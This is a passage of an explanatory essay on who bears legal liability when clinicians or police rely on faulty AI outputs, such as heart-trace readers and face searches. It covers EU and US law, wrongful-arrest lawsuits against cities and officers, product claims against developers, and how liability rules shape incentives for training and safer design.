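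Developers of medical AI may end up with fewer duties under the Act than Articles 13 and 14 suggest. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in those articles. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would keep its duty to assign competent staff.

A hospital can also take on the developer's duties by turning a general chatbot into a high-risk medical system. The original developer must then tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore avoid sharing what it knows about operators' mistakes by adding this prohibition to its terms.

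### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient can claim compensation from the developer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write the rules into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

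A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Under the directive's introductory notes, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. If a tired nurse accepts the words "atrial fibrillation" without checking the trace, that could be a similar lapse. The notes also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer might not escape liability by writing "for trained cardiologists only".

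An operator's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Suppose software accepts a heart trace it should have rejected as too noisy, a doctor prescribes an unnecessary blood thinner without looking at the trace, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. If a court finds the software defective, the patient can recover the full amount from the developer. The developer can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

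The directive would be less help to someone like Angela Lipps. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not the loss of liberty itself. A person wrongly jailed after a face search would need to prove one of the listed harms, and would have to seek compensation for the time in jail under other national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims against deployers.

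### The FDA's reliance on clinicians

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a decision-support tool depends partly on what its user can check. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, provided that it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
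- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The heart-reading software in the earlier examples is a device because it fails the first condition. A tool that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a treatment could meet all four conditions.

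The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance advises developers to explain in plain language who should use the software, what information it needs, how it reaches a recommendation and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions has difficulty meeting the fourth condition, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also relaxed its 2022 position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

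The fourth condition requires a developer to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, but not to show that they catch errors. It assumes that clinicians who can review the basis have the time and knowledge to judge it. The CORA study gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because physicians who could see the tool's sources often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

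The exclusion also means that the FDA does not review these tools as devices before sale, so it cannot ask for human factors validation. A tool can therefore be sold without being tested with users because the law relies on those users to catch its mistakes. A defender of the exclusion could compare the software to a medical textbook, which doctors consult at their own professional risk. The comparison works best for an experienced doctor with time to read, and less well for a junior doctor working outside their specialty, who may not recognise a wrong recommendation.

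### When a city is liable for failing to train

Americans who sue over a wrongful arrest mostly use Section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while using government authority. Officers can often rely on qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Cities do not have this immunity, but they are not liable just because they employ the officer. A city is liable only if the violation resulted from its own policy, practice or custom, or from a senior official's decision, as the court explained in *Miller v. Nye County* (Animal Legal & Historical Center), a Nevada case about the death of a dog.

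Poor training can count as a city policy. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Supreme Court required proof that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights and that the lack of training caused the violation. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), it held that a plaintiff must ordinarily show a pattern of similar violations, which would have alerted the city to the problem. One incident is enough only if the need for training was obvious. The Court's example is a city that gives its officers guns without teaching them when they can legally shoot.

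A face search does not fit that example neatly. A city can argue that every detective already knows to check where a suspect was, so they needed no special course. That argument is weaker if officers believe a software match can be 100% certain and nobody has told them otherwise.

### Reno and the missing training

The suit over Jason Killinger's arrest may test this question. The arresting officer acknowledged having no training in face recognition, according to This Is Reno's podcast (2026). Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* reports that federal judge Miranda Du held that the officer had qualified immunity for the arrest but let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Claims against the officer for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricated evidence continued. Killinger had already settled with the casino for an undisclosed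 sum.

The ACLU and the Innocence Project backed Killinger's lawsuit in September 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). The following month, Burt (2026) wrote in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability would depend on training.

Two of the officer's statements are useful to Killinger's lawyers. The officer said that such arrests had happened many times, which could help to show a custom or pattern, but the lawyers would need to find out whether the other arrests were unlawful. The officer also admitted that the match needed corroboration, which gives some support to the claim that training would have prevented the arrest.

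### Rulings in Kentucky and Detroit

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech, citing Reuters. He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing.

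Meredith saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling helps future plaintiffs, but other courts do not have to follow a trial judge. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove that the detective had nothing besides the match.

The Florence police have a policy of treating face searches only as leads, and the claim there is against the detective. Reno had no policy, and its officer escaped the claim over the arrest while the city became a defendant. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest how a written policy can move the blame from the city to the officer. That would be a poor result if the city knew its officers ignored the policy.

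A Detroit case shows that police may need little corroboration of a face search to avoid liability. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a photo lineup from which the victim picked her. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed her suit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal.

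Many courts hold that probable cause can exist even when the chance of guilt is below 50%, and judges avoid setting an exact number. A court may therefore accept a lineup as corroboration even when the candidate is a lookalike and the witness's choice adds very little evidence.

### The Lipps suit and the Detroit settlement

Angela Lipps sued the city of Fargo and a detective in September 2026. She wants $10 million, plus punitive damages from the detective. Federal law does not allow punitive damages against a city. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026), she alleges that Fargo's police had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition at the time. She also alleges that the detective did not disclose that the search had used the photo on the fake identity card, or that face recognition matches are only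 leads.

These alleged omissions matter because a judge's warrant usually protects an officer who applied for it honestly. Before Lipps sued, O'Neal pointed out other difficulties in *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*. Fargo can blame others because prosecutors requested the warrant, a judge approved it, and part of her time in jail resulted from the process of moving her between states.

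Fargo adopted its rules on face searches in March 2026, after the arrest became public. Lipps can cite them as an example of what the city could have done earlier, but American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier fault.

Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit is the clearest example of one that led to training. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the city paid him $300,000 in 2024. According to the ACLU, which represented him, the settlement requires Detroit to train officers in the risks of face recognition, including its higher rate of false matches for people of colour. It bars arrests based only on a face search, or on a lineup that directly follows a search without other evidence. Detroit also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

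The ACLU's summary of these terms describes what officers must learn but mentions no test of whether they have learned it. There is only weak evidence that face-comparison courses work, so the limit on arrests probably protects people more than the training does.

### Why developers are seldom defendants

None of the defendants in these suits is a face-search developer.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Position |
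|---|---|---|
| Killinger | Officer and city of Reno | Officer immune for the arrest; claims continued in October 2026 |
| Osorio | Florence detective | Judge refused to dismiss in November 2026 |
| Lipps | City of Fargo and a detective | Filed in September 2026 |
| Dillon | City of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the Jacksonville sheriff | Filed in 2026 |
| Woodruff | Detroit officer | Dismissed in August 2025 |
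| Robert Williams | City of Detroit and a detective | Settled in 2024 |

The choice of law explains much of this. Section 1983 applies to people who use government authority, and a company that only licenses software usually doesn't use it. A plaintiff who wins under Section 1983 can also recover legal fees from the defendant. A product claim rarely allows the plaintiff to recover fees and requires expensive evidence about how the software works.

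Product law also developed around physical injuries and damaged goods, but a person who is wrongly arrested mainly loses liberty, income and reputation. American courts have often hesitated to treat information as a product. The plaintiff may not know which software to blame. Kimberlee Williams's name, for example, came from a search by an unidentified member of an email list.

Developers can also point to their warnings. In a Cleveland murder case, police relied on a Clearview AI report with a disclaimer that its results were only leads and should not be the sole basis for an arrest. Gizmodo's *Police use of facial recognition backfires in murder case* reports that defence lawyers accused the police of leaving Clearview's role out of the warrant application. The trial judge excluded the evidence found in the resulting search of the suspect's home. A jury could easily decide that an officer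 who ignored such a warning was the only one at fault.

### When a product claim could succeed

Someone harmed by a tool can argue that the developer failed to warn adequately or that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. In either case, they must show that an adequate warning or the alternative design would probably have prevented the harm. Foreseeable misuse by the operator does not automatically defeat the claim.

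In August 2025 a Miami jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot. The driver had looked down for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and gave them too much confidence in it. Tesla said it would appeal.

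The closest medical case, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), involves ordinary software. A federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital ordering system had led to too little monitoring of a patient's oxygen level after surgery. The court did not decide whether the software was defective, but it left open the possibility that a jury could blame a screen's design for what a clinician ordered.

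A state can also make a developer responsible for informing operators, even before anyone proves an injury. In 2024 Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital records, over allegedly misleading claims about the software's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers about known limitations, foreseeable misuse and any training they need to use its products properly. This was a consumer-protection case, not a patient's product claim.

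No American court appears to have held a developer of face-search or clinical AI liable for a wrong decision by a trained user. An arrested person with a case like Dillon's would probably do better claiming that the software was badly designed than that its warnings were inadequate. Jacksonville Beach's written order already described search results as leads, so another warning might have changed nothing. Software that refused a photo of a screen could have stopped the search. But the plaintiff would need to show that the refusal was technically reasonable and that police would not have submitted another bad photo.

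Patients who sue over a medical device face two more obstacles. In many states, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, though this defence is weaker if its own tests showed that doctors routinely missed the warning. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process, but fewer over those cleared through the 510(k) route.

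### Who should pay for unskilled use

Deployers control staffing and workload, while developers control the tool's design. Liability for injuries gives each a reason to improve what it controls. A hospital might train its nurses and give them more time, for example, and a developer might test the tool with representative users and design it to reject bad inputs.

Suppose 100 clinics each use heart-reading software 1,000 times a year. The software is wrong in 5% of uses, staff catch 60% of the errors, and each missed error causes $1,000 of harm on average. A course costing each clinic $4,000 a year would raise its catch rate to 70%, preventing five harmful errors, or $5,000 of harm, a year. The developer could redesign the screen for $300,000 a year, which would add another 10 points to the catch rate at every clinic and prevent $500,000 of harm a year.

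| Who pays for the harm | Clinic saves by buying the course | Developer saves by redesigning | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | $5,000 | $0 | Course only |
| Developer | $0 | $500,000 | Redesign only |
| Each pays half | $2,500 | $250,000 | Neither |

The course and the redesign are both worth their cost, but if the clinic and the developer split every bill in half, neither would act, because each would pay the full cost of its own measure and receive only half the benefit. A better rule would make each party pay for the harm that its own reasonable precaution would have prevented. The clinic would then risk $5,000 by skipping the course, and the developer would risk $500,000 by skipping the redesign. In practice, clinics might also pay more for a safer tool, but only if they could tell that it was safer.

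A court can apply that rule only if it knows what each precaution achieves, and nobody has good evidence of what training achieves. A city or hospital that fears a lawsuit may therefore buy a course that looks responsible in court but doesn't change the catch rate. Individual officers have even less reason to change, because they seldom pay when they are sued. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that American governments paid 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in police civil rights cases.

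Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems, because a failure-to-warn claim depends partly on what the company knew or should have known. If monitoring shows that clinics catch only 30% of a tool's errors, that finding could become a patient's best evidence, and punitive damages become more likely if the company did nothing. A lawyer might advise the company not to collect the figure. Cities have a similar incentive under the pattern requirement, since a city that never traces wrongful arrests back to face searches has no record of a pattern.

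The EU's approach reduces this temptation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer can be liable for a defect it didn't know about, so not knowing offers little protection. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence it holds, but not a catch rate it never measured. The AI Act's monitoring duty could lead developers to measure it once the duty takes effect, if regulators ask for data on operators as well as on the model.

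Under a 2005 US federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient-safety organisations, and patients generally cannot use those analyses in a lawsuit, though they can still get the original medical records. Lawmakers could give developers similar protection for catch rates and user tests that they share promptly with a regulator, and withdraw it from any developer that finds a serious problem and does not act. Patients could still sue over injuries, and developers would have less to fear from measuring how people use their tools.
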